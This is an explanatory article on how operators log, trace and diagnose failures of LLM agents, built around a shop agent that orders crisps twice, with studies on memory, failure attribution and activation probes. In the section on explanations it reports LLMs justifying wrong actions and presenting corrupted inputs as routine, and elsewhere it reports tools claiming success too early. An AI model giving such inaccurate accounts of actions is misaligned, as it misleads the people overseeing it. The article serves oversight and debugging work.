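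Before some of the tests, agents could learn from earlier runs, one of which contained the same kind of failure. The benefit varied by model and environment. In Jericho, the best memory method raised avoidance from 30.1% to 43.1% for Qwen3-32B, but only from 31.3% to 32.2% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 improved much more in ALFWorld, from 18.5% to 35.8%.

An agent can draw the wrong lesson from a bad run. Both models recognised that a run had gone badly in about 94% of cases, but correctly found and explained the failure in fewer than 30%. Agents avoided single-step errors 48.5% of the time when the explanation was fully correct, and 37.3% otherwise. A wrong lesson enters the memory store just as the shop's false note did, and the agent may follow it in later runs.

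Huang and colleagues also conclude that agents forget lessons as unrelated runs accumulate. With the EvoTest method, avoidance in one set of Jericho tests fell from 48.1% to 16.7% when nine unrelated runs followed the useful one. But avoidance also fell from 23.3% to 8.3% for the agent with no memory, which had nothing to forget. The later percentages are consistent with only 11 or 12 test cases, so the drop may come largely from a smaller and harder set of tests.

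### Does the risk of failure rise with time?

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), a study listed at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, tested whether agents become less reliable the longer they run, as the examples so far might suggest. It adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 simulated minutes, the agent could reply that it would wait or that it would eat the marshmallow. Eating it ended the run, and an agent that waited all 20 minutes received two.

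The team ran 84,540 trajectories with eight models, most of them small or old, such as Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B. They varied whether agents could see what others did, whether agents had to question themselves before deciding, and what character the prompt gave them, such as a child, an older person or someone who craved the sweet.

They measured the hazard, which is the chance of failing at a step for agents that have not failed already. If $T$ is the step at which an agent eats the marshmallow, the hazard at step $t$ is

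$$h(t) = \Pr(T = t \mid T \geq t).$$

The $p^n$ model assumes that the risk of failure is the same at every step. By the paper's main measure, 17.6% of agents ate early. A constant risk of about 1% per minute would produce that total, but in this task the risk was highest at the first minute, when 6.2% ate, and then averaged about 0.7% per minute.

The risk stayed low throughout for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mainly in the first few minutes. For Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small, the risk rose again from about minute 14. Averaging over models would hide this late rise, and a ten-step test would miss it.

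The odds of eating at any given minute were 8.65 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult. When the team removed the characters, almost every agent waited until the end. Eating early is irrational if the goal is to collect more marshmallows, but less clearly so for an agent prompted to act like a child who craves one. The study therefore partly measures how models play a role. It also can't show how one error leads to the next, because the first failure ended the run.

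The agents wrote down their reasoning before each choice, and the team sorted the reasons given by those that ate early. Desire for the sweet was the most common reason in the first minutes, at 42.6%. In the last few minutes, it fell to 16.0%, while 19.7% of agents gave reasons such as tiredness, boredom or the effort of waiting.

Waiting can't tire a model, because a model is stateless. Only the text in its context changes between minute 1 and minute 19, and that text includes how much time has passed. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models most likely reproduce the way people write about self-control. They add that the task also limits which reasons are plausible, since an agent can't credibly complain of a long wait in the first minute. They leave open how much each explanation contributes.

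The stated reasons also varied with the assigned character. Agents playing a child mostly cited desire, while those playing an older person mostly weighed pros and cons. The team analysed reasons only from agents that ate, so we can't tell from their figures whether agents that kept waiting mentioned fatigue just as often. A better test of what caused the late failures would be to change the context, for example by removing the count of minutes, and see whether the risk still rose.

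## What should be logged so that a failure can be explained?

An ordinary log of tool calls shows only that the agent placed two orders before 40 boxes of crisps arrived on Friday. To explain the second order, the operator also needs a record of what the model received on Thursday, what the scaffold did between model calls, and where each note in the memory store came from.

### A record of each step

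Tests such as resampling a step or inserting a missing note start from a stored context, so an operator who hasn't kept one can't run them. A useful record of one step would contain the following:

| What to record | What the operator can find out |
|---|---|
| The exact context sent to the model, including instructions and tool descriptions | Whether the model had the information it needed |
| Each observation as the environment returned it and as the model received it | Whether the scaffold cut or garbled it |
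| Each memory search: the query, the notes returned, their scores, and the next few notes in the ranking | Whether a needed note was absent from the store or ranked just too low |
| Each memory write: the old and new versions with their dates, and the message or page behind the change | Where a false or outdated note began |
| The model's reasoning text, if the provider returns it | What the model stated about the facts before it acted |
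| The action, with token probabilities if the provider exposes them | Whether another action was a close option |
| The temperature, other sampling settings, random seed and exact model version | Whether a later test uses the same agent |
| The resulting change in the environment | Whether the action had the effect that the tool reported |

The exact context is the text that the scaffold sent to the model after inserting notes, dropping old messages and listing the tools. Rebuilding it later from a template is risky because a developer may have changed the template. The record should include tool descriptions because Li and colleagues found that renaming a single input field can change which tool a model chooses.

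The log also needs the text of each note, not just an identifier. If an update has overwritten Tuesday's note, the identifier leads to the new text, not the text the model read. The log should also record searches that find nothing. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the data that programs record about their own operation, points out that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting.

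Where possible, the log should use an independent source to record changes in the environment, because Shao and colleagues found that a tool can report success too early. For example, the shop could compare the agent's record of an order with the supplier's order book.

### The second order in the trace

Suppose on Thursday the agent searches its notes for an existing crisp order. If it finds one, it checks the order's status on the supplier's website before deciding what to do. The searches below use the invented similarity scores from the earlier example, in which the scaffold returns the top three notes.

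| Field | The scaffold missed the note | The model misread the status | The model had the facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory query | "Do we need crisps for the weekend?" | "Have we ordered crisps for the weekend?" | "Have we ordered crisps for the weekend?" |
| Notes returned | Sales (0.78), sunny weekends (0.74), prices (0.70) | Tuesday's order (0.80), sales (0.71), sunny weekends (0.66) | Tuesday's order (0.80), sales (0.71), sunny weekends (0.66) |
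| Next note in the ranking | Tuesday's order (0.69) | Prices (0.62) | Prices (0.62) |
| Supplier's page, raw | Not opened | "20 boxes, scheduled for Friday" | "20 boxes, scheduled for Friday" |
| Page text in the context | None | Same as the raw page | Same as the raw page |
| Reasoning text | "Stock is low and there is no open order" | "The Friday order fell through" | "20 boxes arrive on Friday" |
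| Action | Order 20 boxes | Order 20 boxes | Order 20 boxes |
| Supplier's order book | Two orders of 20 boxes | Two orders of 20 boxes | Two orders of 20 boxes |

If the scaffold didn't retrieve the note, the operator can see that Tuesday's order ranked fourth, scoring 0.01 below the last note returned. If the order isn't among the near misses, the operator should check Tuesday's memory writes to see whether the agent ever saved it.

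In the case where the scaffold found the note, the raw page matches the page text in the context, so the scaffold did not cut the status. Only the reasoning text can then show whether the model misread the status or read it correctly and reordered anyway. Without that text, the operator has to test the model on the page alone.

Token probabilities can show that the agent nearly chose to wait. The log should include them for the reasoning as well as the tool call, since the agent may have come close to choosing differently earlier in the text.

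### Linking a wrong answer to an earlier memory operation

Some causes lie outside the failed step. In the example of the misread web page, the agent wrote a false note on Thursday and left the shelves empty eight days later. A log in time order contains both events, along with everything unrelated that happened in between.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, record the links between such events as a graph. They add tracing statements to a memory system's code, which note every operation, the pieces of text it took in and the pieces it produced. Each piece of text is a node, each operation is a node, and the links run from inputs to operations to outputs. For the shop's false note, part of the graph would look like this, with operations in bold:

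supplier's page → **write note** → "the supplier cancelled the crisps" → **search notes** → Friday's context → **call model** → order from a second supplier

The aim is to find the earliest decisive faulty operation, which the paper writes as

$$o^* = \underset{o \in \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{G})}{\arg\min}\; t_o.$$

Here $t_o$ is the time of operation $o$, and $\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{G})$ is the set of candidates in the graph $\mathcal{G}$. A candidate must be faulty, and every operation that fed into it must have worked correctly. Correcting its output must also be enough to give the right final answer if every later operation that depends on it works perfectly. In the example, the candidate is the operation that turned "scheduled" into a note about a cancellation.

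The assumption about later operations can hide a second error. If the model would have ordered from the second supplier even with a correct note, the definition still treats the note as the cause and leaves out the bad decision. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real failures can have several independent causes, but they focus on cases with one.

An LLM searches the graph starting from the failed question and a few stored messages that closely match the question and its correct answer. It takes the earliest item on its list and reads every operation that used or produced it. If those operations were correct, the LLM adds the relevant outputs to the list and continues until it finds the fault or runs out of steps. The team also tried a simpler method, where the LLM searches a text log of the operations by keyword.

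They compared both methods with giving an LLM the log all at once. The test covered 160 failures that people had traced by hand, from four memory systems answering questions about long conversations. These are the results with GPT-5.4 doing the diagnosis:

| Method | Found the faulty operation | Named the type of error | Tokens per failure | Minutes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log all at once | 18.8% | 51.9% | 1.17 million | 0.9 |
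| Following the graph | 38.1% | 54.4% | 1.88 million | 4.1 |
| Keyword search | 46.3% | 53.8% | 0.30 million | 1.0 |

The traces could reach tens of megabytes, so the all-at-once method had to discard many early operations. Keyword search was the best and cheapest method overall, so the benefit of following links is less clear than the graph's design suggests. Following the graph did slightly better than keyword search on Mem0 (59.2% compared with 55.0%) but far worse on another system, EverMemOS (7.5% compared with 35.0%). Deng and colleagues explain that keyword search tends to jump to operations near the final answer. This helps when the fault is in retrieval or the response, as in most of EverMemOS's failures, but not when the system lost information while writing a note. With a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, no method found the faulty operation more than 14.2% of the time.

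The graph method also needs the correct answer, which it uses to choose where to start. The shop's operator knows the answer because the supplier's page shows that the order was still open, but an operator investigating an unfamiliar complaint may not. On three of the memory systems, telling the LLM which original messages contained the evidence and how the system worked raised its success further, from 44.2% to 58.3%.

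Even imperfect diagnoses can guide a repair. Deng and colleagues used the graph method to choose which of Mem0's prompts an automatic tool should rewrite. After three rounds, Mem0's score on LoCoMo rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. When the tool rewrote prompts without a diagnosis, the score fell to 44.7%. These results cover one system on one benchmark, and part of the gap between the two final scores is due to the harm done by rewriting without a diagnosis.

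Their diagnosis of Mem0 also found updates that changed a note's date but not its content. An operator who logged only the text of each note would have missed these updates.

### What OpenTelemetry's conventions record

OpenTelemetry publishes shared names and formats for recording what an agent does, so operators can inspect different agents with the same tools. The basic unit is a span, a timed record of one operation that can contain other spans. OpenTelemetry's 2026 guide *Inside the LLM Call* shows a coding assistant's run as one span for the agent, containing a span for each model call and tool call. According to the guide, VS Code Copilot exports full traces, while Claude Code exports metrics and log events and has trace support in beta.

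OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* separate basic facts about an operation from its content, which instrumentation records only if someone opts in:

| Operation | Required or recommended, where available | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Provider, model requested, model that replied, temperature, seed, token counts, reason the output ended | Instructions, messages sent, output, tool definitions |
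| Retrieval | Data source and any error | Query text, identifiers and scores of retrieved documents |
| Tool call | Tool's name, type and description | Arguments and result |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add the agent's name, identifier and version, along with an identifier for the conversation.

With the default settings, the shop's operator could see that the agent searched its notes and ordered crisps, and whether it opened the supplier's website. If it never opened the website, that would hint at a memory failure. But the operator couldn't tell whether the agent misread the status on the website or read it correctly and reordered anyway. Both failures would leave the same sequence of spans, because the trace wouldn't include the page or the agent's reasoning.

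Turning on content capture solves much of this. The operator can then compare a tool's recorded result with the messages sent in the next model call and find text that the scaffold removed in between. But if the tool itself shortened the page before returning it, both versions would be incomplete. The conventions also allow software to shorten messages before recording them, so an operator who wants to resample a step should turn that option off.

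Some parts of the per-step record still need custom fields. The model-call span has no field for token probabilities. The retrieval span covers the documents that a search returned but not those that ranked just below the cutoff, and it doesn't require the returned documents' text or version. The listed operations include retrieval but not writing to a memory store. Latitude, a tracing service, describes standard OpenTelemetry as having separate spans for creating, updating, deleting and searching memories, so its documentation may follow a later version of the standard.

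The conventions have changed in both content and location. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository and says the project no longer maintains the old page. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports that, on 21 August, the repository still marked the conventions as "Development" and had no official release. Tools built for older versions are supposed to keep using the old field names unless the user switches them. An operator who combines traces from two tools may therefore have to translate between field names, and should record which version of the conventions each tool used.

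### Replaying a run and rerunning it

In a replay, the operator feeds the stored model outputs and tool results back through the scaffold in their original order. The model doesn't run again, and the scaffold places no real orders. If the scaffold's code is unchanged and contains no randomness, every replay should give the same actions. Replay is a good way to check the scaffold, for example to test whether a new search method would have found Tuesday's note. It can't show whether the model would have waited after seeing that note, because the model produced the stored reply without the note in its context.

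A rerun calls the model and tools again. The model may choose a different action because of sampling alone, and the world may have changed. In a rerun on Saturday, Friday's delivery would already be on the shelves, and if the rerun were connected to the real supplier, the agent could place a third order.

One successful rerun is therefore poor evidence that a repair worked. If the agent placed the duplicate order in 30% of runs before the repair, a single rerun would avoid it 70% of the time even if the repair did nothing. Bringing that chance below 5% would take nine clean runs in a row, since $0.7^9$ is about 0.04.

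Resampling a single step combines the two approaches by reusing the stored observations and calling the model again. If the model reordered in 96 of 100 samples of Thursday's context, but in only 4 of 100 once the operator had added the missing note, the note's absence would explain nearly all the duplicate orders from that context. The method works until the agent does something it didn't do in the original run. If it emails the supplier about the order, for instance, the trace contains no reply, so the operator needs a simulated supplier or a restorable copy of the environment to continue.

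Correcting an early error and rerunning everything after it can also mislead. Deng and colleagues rejected this as a practical test because it takes a lot of computation over long histories and because a later part of the system can still fail. A rerun that also fails therefore doesn't rule out the corrected operation as a cause of the original failure.

### Why an agent's own explanation is weak evidence

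If asked why it ordered twice, the agent can only write an explanation from the text the scaffold gives it now, because the model keeps no record of Thursday's call. A different model could write an equally plausible explanation from the same transcript. Asking why also implies that there was a reason, which makes the model more likely to supply one.

Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested explanations of this kind in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*. Their agent was a program, not an LLM, that kept a numerical estimate of electricity demand, updated it from German grid data and raised or lowered generation. At every step, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini wrote one sentence explaining the agent's action. The LLM received the action, the agent's old and new estimates, the latest reading, a forecast, and the gap between supply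 and demand. The researchers could check the explanations against the agent's estimate because they could read it directly.

One test added 600 megawatts to every demand reading for ten steps. The agent's estimate drifted by up to 490 megawatts, about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. The three models each wrote ten explanations during those steps, and none of the 30 mentioned a problem with the readings. In one, GPT-4o described the agent's response to a false reading as routine.

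But the models had little chance of noticing the false reading, because they saw one step at a time and had no independent measurement of demand. In GPT-4o's example, the reading was 480 megawatts above the forecast, not much more than the agent's normal average error of 403. Raval and colleagues tested only this size of error and did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught it. The result shows that an explanation based on a corrupted input can sound normal, but not that these models can't detect corruption.

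In another test, the researchers chose 20 cases per model in which the agent had moved generation in the wrong direction. An action counted as wrong if demand then moved the other way and the agent's own planning calculation favoured an opposite action. GPT-4o and Claude each justified the wrong action in 16 of the 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. The numbers in these explanations were correct, but the models described the error in terms such as caution about costs or following the forecast.

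These rates probably overstate the problem. The prompt asked why the agent had chosen the action, presented it as deliberate and told the model to focus on practical implications, "not the math". The models also didn't see the planning calculation or the demand that followed, so they lacked some of the information that showed the action was wrong. Raval and colleagues call the rates upper bounds, and their logs don't record how they selected the cases. Still, an operator who asks "Why did you order more crisps?" gives the model a similar prompt. Asking whether the order was consistent with the notes might work better, though the researchers didn't test a neutral question.

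Reasoning that the model writes before acting is better evidence, but it can still leave out the cause. Raval and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which changes to the input affected models' answers but did not appear in their stated reasoning. In maze experiments by Okcu and colleagues (2026), the reasoning text affected the agent's move, but its preference had usually settled well before the text stated a decision.

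The operator can test a stated reason by changing the context. Suppose the agent writes that it chose a supplier for its fast delivery. If the agent still chooses that supplier after the operator swaps the delivery times, but changes its choice after the operator reverses the list, the supplier's position in the list probably mattered more than the stated reason.

### Hidden reasoning, private data and storage

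Some commercial providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. A summary may omit the sentence in which the model misread the order status. Some providers also carry hidden reasoning from one call to the next, so the stored text is not the complete context and a resampled step may behave differently. The operator can have the agent fill in a visible field before each order, such as "boxes already due". This gives the operator something to check, but it also changes the agent, because the field's contents become part of the context.

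Full traces can contain customers' names, addresses and messages. OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default to protect privacy and because of its size. It suggests recording content directly in the spans when the volume is manageable and privacy rules allow it, for example before a product's release. For live systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, it recommends storing content separately under its own access controls and putting only a reference in the trace. It had not yet defined a common format for those references.

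Replacing names with placeholders in a trace can make a failure harder to reproduce. The placeholders change the tokens the model receives and can change what a memory search returns. Murshed found that search results depended heavily on the form of a name. Using the same placeholder for the same person throughout at least preserves the links between records.

The cost of storing every context grows quickly because each one repeats most of the last. If each step adds $s$ tokens and the scaffold drops nothing, storing the full context at all $n$ steps takes

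$$s\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. With 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each, that is 5.05 million tokens, or about 20 megabytes at four bytes per token. Storing each message once, with a list of which messages each context contained and in what order, takes about 0.4 megabytes plus the lists. The operator can still rebuild every context exactly, provided that the scaffold saves any edited or summarised message as a new one.

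Many monitoring systems save money by keeping only a random share of traces. This works poorly for memory failures, because the evidence may be split across two runs. If the shop keeps 10% of its daily runs at random, it has only a 1% chance of keeping both Tuesday's and Thursday's. Keeping every trace for a limited period avoids this, but the period has to be longer than the delay between an error and its effect. In the misread web page example, if logs were kept for only a week, the record of the page would have been gone by the time the shelves were found empty.

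## How well can the cause of a failure be found from a trace?

Failure attribution means identifying the earliest step whose error caused a run to fail, and what kind of error it was. A complete trace contains the evidence, but in *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) spent an average of 20 to 24 minutes labelling each trace by hand. Language models are faster, but the best one identifies the right step only about 40% of the time on the long traces of a standard benchmark. Some of that shortfall arises because people disagree about which step is right.

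### When does an error count as the cause?

A trace records what happened, but finding the cause of a failure also requires judging what would have happened if a step had gone differently. Suppose that on Thursday the shop's agent searches the supplier's website for "crips", gets no results, corrects the spelling, then misreads the order's status and places a duplicate order. Avoiding the earlier spelling mistake would not have prevented the duplicate, but reading the status correctly probably would have.

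The test is therefore counterfactual: would the run have succeeded if the agent had got this step right? Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, defines the decisive error in this way. Because agents vary from run to run, the answer is really a probability. The effect of correcting step $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = \Pr(\text{success} \mid t \text{ corrected}) - \Pr(\text{success} \mid t \text{ left as it was}).$$

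In both cases the steps before $t$ stay the same and the agent continues freely afterwards. The cause is the earliest error for which $\Delta_t$ is clearly above zero.

Annotators can't read $\Delta_t$ off a trace, so they have to estimate it, and research teams use different rules. Barke and colleagues label the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) look for the error whose later effects best explain the bad outcome. They also point out that Who&When's labels usually mark the first apparent mistake, even if the agent later corrected it.

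These rules can give very different answers. In one Who&When trace, a web-browsing agent couldn't access the documents it needed, and the benchmark labels step 3 as the error. A coordinating agent then switched to a file-reading agent, which saved a paper in one location and tried to open it from another that didn't exist. Barke and colleagues place the critical failure there, at step 33, because the system had recovered from the earlier problem.

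Correcting either step 3 or step 33 could have saved the run, so the counterfactual test doesn't clearly favour step 33. If the browsing agent had opened the documents at step 3, the system might never have needed the file reader. Step 3 is more useful to a developer who wants to improve the browsing agent, and step 33 to one who wants to know when the run became hopeless.

### One failure under three classifications

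Naming the kind of error depends on the categories available. *AgentDebug* sorts errors by the part of the agent involved: memory, reflection, planning, action or system. Barke and colleagues use nine categories that describe what went wrong. Bi and colleagues use ten, grouped under reasoning, control flow (such as loops and stopping too early) and action, in a tool called AgentScope. Their definitions would probably label the shop's duplicate order as follows:

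| What happened on Thursday | AgentDebug | AgentRx | AgentScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scaffold did not retrieve the note | Memory | Under-specified user intent | Insufficient context |
| The model misread the status | Reflection | Misinterpretation of tool output | Wrong context |
| The model had the facts right and reordered anyway | Planning or action | Instruction or plan not followed | Action mismatch |

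Only AgentDebug has a category for memory. AgentRx's checklist for under-specified intent checks whether the agent lacked a necessary fact and went ahead without it, which describes the missing note well. But an operator who saw the category's name would question the owner's instructions, which were clear. AgentScope's description of insufficient context also fits, but its automatic check starts from steps where the agent indicates that information is missing. The shop's agent instead wrote "there is no open order", so the check might skip that step.

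AgentRx's category for misread output also covers cases where the agent uses only part of an output or makes a calculation error with it, so it would include the agent that collected the right handling times but miscalculated their average. *TRAIL* (2025), another classification, counts misinterpreted outputs as reasoning errors. An operator therefore can't compare the share of "reasoning" or "memory" errors across studies without checking what each category includes.

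### The causes of 170 failures

Barke and colleagues labelled 170 failed runs. Of these, 39 came from τ-bench's retail tasks, 42 from Flash, a system that investigates faults in cloud services, and 44 from Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks. The other 45 came from two earlier collections of failures, one of them Who&When. The annotators marked every failure in a run, picked the critical one and gave it a single category. The table shows the percentage of runs in each:

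| Critical failure | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One | Earlier collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of tool output | 20.5 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 33.3 |
| Instruction or plan not followed | 20.5 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 33.3 |
| Under-specified user intent | 33.3 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented information | 2.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| Misunderstood goal | 15.4 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Blocked by a safety rule or website | 0 | 0 | 20.5 | 2.2 |
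| System failure | 2.6 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Unsupported request or invalid tool call | 5.1 | 0 | 6.8 | 4.4 |

Misinterpreting tool output was the most common cause, or tied for most common, everywhere except τ-bench. Across all 170 runs, it accounted for about 31% of the critical failures, while not following an instruction or plan accounted for about 24%.

This is useful evidence that agents often go wrong after receiving the information they needed. It doesn't show that memory failures are rare, because a lost note would appear under some other heading. The figures also don't describe current models very well, since the τ-bench runs, for example, used GPT-4o.

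### Checking each step against constraints

AgentRx, the diagnostic tool that Barke and colleagues built, looks for contradictions before it tries to name a cause. It works in four stages:

1. It converts the trace into a standard format.
2. A language model writes constraints that the run should satisfy. Some come from the tool descriptions and any written policy, and the model adds others at each step from the task and what has happened so far.
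3. Code checks the constraints that concern structured data, and a language model checks those that concern meaning. Each violation goes into a log with its step number and the evidence for it.
4. A language model acting as judge reads the trace, the log and a checklist of questions about each category. It then names the critical step and its category, and it can overrule a violation that seems unimportant.

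In one retail run, the agent looked up a product and reported that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a constraint that checked this number against a count of the options in the tool's response. For the shop, a constraint might require any order status the agent states to match the supplier's page. The agent would violate this constraint by writing that the Friday order fell through.

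This table shows how often GPT-5 named the exact critical step, first as a judge with only the trace and the list of categories, then with the best combination of AgentRx's additions:

| | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One | Earlier collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 29.9% | 80.2% | 32.6% | 51.9% |
| Best AgentRx combination | 42.7% | 82.5% | 35.6% | 61.5% |

AgentRx's headline result is a 75% average improvement in finding the failure step over an adapted version of Who&When's method, but the gain over the same judge working alone is between 2 and 13 percentage points. Even that gain is probably slightly overstated, because the best combination differed between domains and was identified on the same traces used to measure it. Scores on Flash are high in large part because its runs are short, with a median of three steps.

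On τ-bench, the judge with the full evidence recognised every misinterpreted output but none of the under-specified requests, although these were the most common cause of failure.

Violations can also point to a consequence instead of the cause. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent planned as though a PDF had downloaded when it had not. AgentRx identified the cause as a safety filter that blocked the system at step 51. The block did happen, but long after the run had gone wrong.

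### How accurate are current models on Who&When?

Who&When contains 126 short traces from automatically generated agent systems and 58 long ones from hand-built systems. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on part of Who&When. The short traces average 9 steps and the long ones 29, so guessing the faulty step at random would be right about 11% of the time for short traces and 3% for long ones.

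| Prompted model | Right step, short traces | Right step, long traces | Right agent, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 67.9% |

Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is easier than identifying the step that caused it, but less useful. If one agent takes most of the steps, blaming that agent will often be correct, but the operator will still have dozens of steps to read.

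Judging from the percentages, the test sets contain only 63 short and 28 long traces. The best scores are therefore 33 out of 63 (95% confidence interval roughly 40% to 64%) and 11 out of 28 (roughly 24% to 58%). On the short traces, GPT-5.6 Terra leads GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 by one trace. The test sets are too small to rank the models, but the results show that a prompted model is far from reliable at this task.

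The prompt also affects accuracy. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the long traces from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and including a short version of the annotators' guidance. Some of the poor early results may therefore have come from models miscounting the steps.

Breaking the task into smaller questions has had mixed results. Bi and colleagues' AgentScope turns the trace into a graph of annotated steps, has a language model check it for each of the ten kinds of failure, and then chooses among the candidates. With GPT-4o, it identified the right step in 22.4% of Who&When's long traces, compared with 17.2% for the better of two simple prompts. With GPT-5.1, it also scored 22.4%, but the better prompt scored 24.1%. The team reviewed the errors and found that many of AgentScope's wrong answers with GPT-5.1 were later steps in the same chain of events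 as the labelled step.

To get more certain labels, Bi and colleagues inserted errors into successful runs to make them fail, producing 303 test traces. Each run had succeeded without the error, which is good evidence that the error caused the failure. AgentScope with GPT-5.1 found the right step in 31.4% of these traces, compared with only 3.3% for the better prompt. However, the test favours AgentScope because the inserted errors follow the same ten categories that it checks for.

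### Reading the failing step from a model's activations

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether a model diagnosing a trace still has information about the right step in its activations when it names the wrong one. They studied seven small open-weight models because hosted models don't expose their activations.

They trained probes in three stages. First the model reads a trace, and the researchers save its activations at the last token of each step, at two points in every layer. They then pool the steps from all the training traces and fit a linear classifier to separate the labelled failing steps from the rest. Each trace has only one failing step, so the training gives those examples extra weight. On a new trace, the probe gives step $k$ the score

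$$s_k = w^{\top}\hat{x}_k + b,$$

where $\hat{x}_k$ is the rescaled activations and $w$ and $b$ are the values learned in training. The step with the highest score is the probe's answer.

A probe leaves the model's own answer unchanged. To change it, the team used a method they call grafting, which relies on attention heads, the parallel attention calculations within each layer:

1. **Find the locator heads.** As the model is about to answer, each head spreads its attention over the steps of the trace. The researchers keep up to five heads whose most-attended step most often matches the labelled one in the training traces.
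2. **Find the writer heads.** These are up to five heads that contribute most directly to the logit of the step number the model gives, right or wrong.
3. **Connect them.** On a new trace, the locator heads vote for a step. The researchers then change the output of each writer head in the direction that raises the logit of that step's number.

If $z_i$ is the output of writer head $i$ and $v_i$ the direction that favours the chosen number, the change is

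$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \beta\,\frac{\lVert z_{\text{last}}\rVert}{\lVert v_i\rVert}\,v_i,$$

where $z_{\text{last}}$ is the combined output of the layer's heads at the final token and $\beta$ sets the strength of the change.

On the short traces, Qwen 2.5 7B identified the right step 12.7% of the time when prompted to consider the steps one at a time, which is close to guessing. A probe on the same model reached 47.6%, and grafting reached 30.2%. On the long traces, the same prompt never found the right step, while the probe found it in 28.6% of cases and grafting in 10.7%. The probe and grafting both beat every prompt tested on all seven models, for both short and long traces.

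Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap". The activations contain information that the answers don't reflect, but the comparison is uneven because the probes and grafts learned from labelled traces of the same kind, while the prompts relied on instructions. A probe could also learn a pattern in the benchmark, such as errors tending to come early in a trace, and the comparison includes no baseline that uses position alone. The paper also doesn't explain how the team chose which layer's probe to report, and picking the best of dozens by test score would inflate the result.

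Grafting can diagnose an unlabelled trace, but it needs labelled traces to find the locator heads. An operator would have to label some failures by hand first, and probably do so again for a very different agent. The test sets are also small. On the long traces, Qwen got two answers right with the best prompt and three with grafting.

The probe also can't use information from later steps, because these models read from left to right and the activations at a given step depend only on the text up to that step. A probe may detect that the shop's agent misread a page, but it can't take into account whether the agent noticed the mistake an hour later. Probes that predict an agent's next error from that agent's activations are a separate use of the technique.

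### Correcting a step and running the agent again

A more direct test of a suspected cause is to correct the step, rerun the agent from there and see whether it now succeeds. DoVer, a tool by Ma and colleagues, automates this. It splits a failed run into attempts, each starting with a new plan. For each attempt, a language model picks a suspect step and rewrites the plan or an instruction there. The tool then restores the system to its saved state just before that step, applies the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each edit.

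A suspicion counts as supported if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if at least two reruns follow the new instruction but make little progress and the task still fails. Often the agents don't carry out the edit properly, which leaves the result inconclusive. With GPT-4o running the agents, the outcomes were:

| Tasks | Attempts edited | Supported | Partly supported | Refuted | Inconclusive |
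|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web tasks) | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA tasks from Who&When | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

Refuting a suspected cause is informative. In one case, the language model attributed a failure to a browsing agent not finding a data file. After an edit instructing it to open the file, the agent did so, but the task still failed. The agent had already opened the file in the original run.

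Some inconclusive results were useful too. One edit told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen instead. After the researchers added one and fixed the handling of PDFs, DoVer could solve three tasks whose results had been inconclusive.

The success rate for individual reruns was 17.6% on the first two sets of tasks, 27.5% on the third, and 49.0% on a set of maths problems with a different agent system. Some of these runs might have succeeded the second time without any edit, so a successful rerun doesn't prove that DoVer found the cause of the failure. The maths system solved about 91% of its problems at the first attempt, so some of its failures were probably bad luck.

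To separate the two, an operator needs a comparison group of reruns with the suspect step unchanged. DoVer's main results don't include one. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that criticise the final answer and then revise it or run one more round, and neither fixed any of 26 failed GAIA tasks. But those methods start from the end of the failed run, so they don't show what a fresh attempt from the middle would achieve.

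Three reruns can easily give the wrong answer about whether an edit helps. Suppose a run has a 30% chance of succeeding when the agent simply continues again from the suspect step. An edit that does nothing would still produce at least two successes in three reruns about 22% of the time. An edit that raises the chance to 60% would produce fewer than two about 35% of the time.

More reruns make $\Delta_t$ easier to measure. With $n$ reruns of each version and success rates of 60% and 30%, the standard error of the difference is

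$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.7}{n}}.$$

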